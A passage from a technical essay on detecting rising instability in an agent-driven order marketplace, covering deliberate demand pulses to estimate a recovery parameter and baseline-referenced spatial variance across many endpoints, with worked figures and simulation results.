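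One such pulse isn't enough, because ordinary shocks blur the curve. But a reading carries more information about phi when the backlog is far from its usual level, in proportion to the square of that distance. After a pulse of A orders, the squared distances add up to A²/(1 − phi²) as the excess fades. In an ordinary hour the squared distance averages sigma²/(1 − phi²). Dividing the first by the second gives

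(A/sigma)²

One pulse is worth this many hours of ordinary readings. With hourly shocks of 50 orders, a pulse of 200 orders is worth 16 hours. The table assumes one pulse every 12 hours, which is long enough for nearly all of the excess to fade.

| Size of pulse | Worth in ordinary readings | Time to match a 540-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| No pulses | 0 hours | 22.5 days |
| 100 orders | 4 hours | 17 days |
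| 200 orders | 16 hours | 10 days |
| 300 orders | 36 hours | 6 days |
| 500 orders | 100 hours | 2.4 days |

Large pulses save the most time, but they may push the marketplace over a threshold or beyond the range where the phi model holds. The backlog's normal fluctuations have a standard deviation of 70 orders, so a pulse of 200 is already fairly large. The operator should start with smaller pulses and stop if an excess fades more slowly than expected. The timing should be random, since agents could learn to expect a pulse that always comes at noon. The extra orders must also be genuine, because agents may respond differently to orders that nobody intends to honour. The operator could hold back some real orders briefly and release them together, though the delay also disturbs the backlog.

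*Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes a Netflix platform that deliberately slows down a service or makes it fail in the live system, and compares a canary group with a baseline group. Most of these experiments check whether the whole system stays healthy, not how fast it recovers.

Pulses measure phi only for the current population. At 5% adoption, they would make the estimate of 0.72 more precise but wouldn't detect the instability at full adoption. They are most useful in a stepwise rollout, where pulses of 200 orders would shorten each step from 22.5 days to about ten.

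### Comparing many endpoints at one moment

Another way to avoid needing a long record is to compare many units at once. If every endpoint has its own queue, the operator can record the lengths of all 100 queues in the same hour and compute the variance across them. Slower recovery lets each queue move further from its usual length, so this variance should rise.

But queues also differ for permanent reasons, such as the number of agents on each endpoint. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) proves that the expected variance across units is the sum of the variance of their usual levels and the variance caused by fluctuations. Suppose these are 25 and 4 in the marketplace. If phi rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the variance from fluctuations grows by 42%, but the total increases only from 29 to 30.7, or 6%. A change in the usual levels could easily hide this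 increase or produce a similar one.

Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, published a remedy in August 2026:

1. While the system is far from any tipping point, average several readings from each unit. This is the unit's baseline.
2. At each later moment, subtract every unit's baseline from its current reading.
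3. Compute the variance of the differences, and check whether it rises more and more steeply as conditions change.

The method was tested on 40 networks with models of epidemics, gene regulation, cooperating species and linked units that each have two stable states. Across the models and directions of change, there were ten ways of approaching a tipping point. In eight of them, the variance steepened significantly before the tipping point in at least 85% of networks. The lowest share among the ten was 60%. Without baselines, the variance often fell as the tipping point approached.

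One snapshot of all units also gave better warnings than 200 readings from a single unit. That comparison favours the snapshot, since someone who could observe every unit wouldn't monitor only one. An operator still needs a series of snapshots to show a trend. With exact baselines and 100 independent endpoints, an operator who took only one snapshot before and one after a rise in phi from 0.7 to 0.8 would detect the rise about half the time.

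Observing only 20% of the units, even when chosen at random, worked nearly as well as observing all of them. All of these results come from simulations, and Bandara and colleagues leave tests on real systems to future work.

Masuda shows that a fluctuation that moves all units equally adds nothing to the variance across units. If surges lift every queue together and the correlation between queues is 0.9, this indicator captures only a tenth of each queue's variance. It therefore misses the shared shocks that make a concurrent control precise. This matters for agents because the whole market can slow down together, as it did when adoption of the copying model grew, so the operator also needs to monitor the total backlog.

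Turnover affects the baselines as well. If five of the 100 endpoints change models and their usual queues grow by ten orders each, the variance after subtracting the old baselines rises from 4 to almost 9, though nothing has become less stable. The log-probability study implied about five model changes every 22.5 days. Each changed endpoint needs about 57 hourly readings to set a new baseline whose error adds no more than 10% to that endpoint's variance.

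This is much less than 540 hours, and the operator can leave out an endpoint while its new baseline is being prepared. If owners migrate with a half-life of six weeks, only about four endpoints would be missing at any time. But new baselines can hide a slow decline, as resetting a detector does. Some of the early warning comes from usual levels drifting apart as conditions worsen, and each new baseline erases that endpoint's drift so far.
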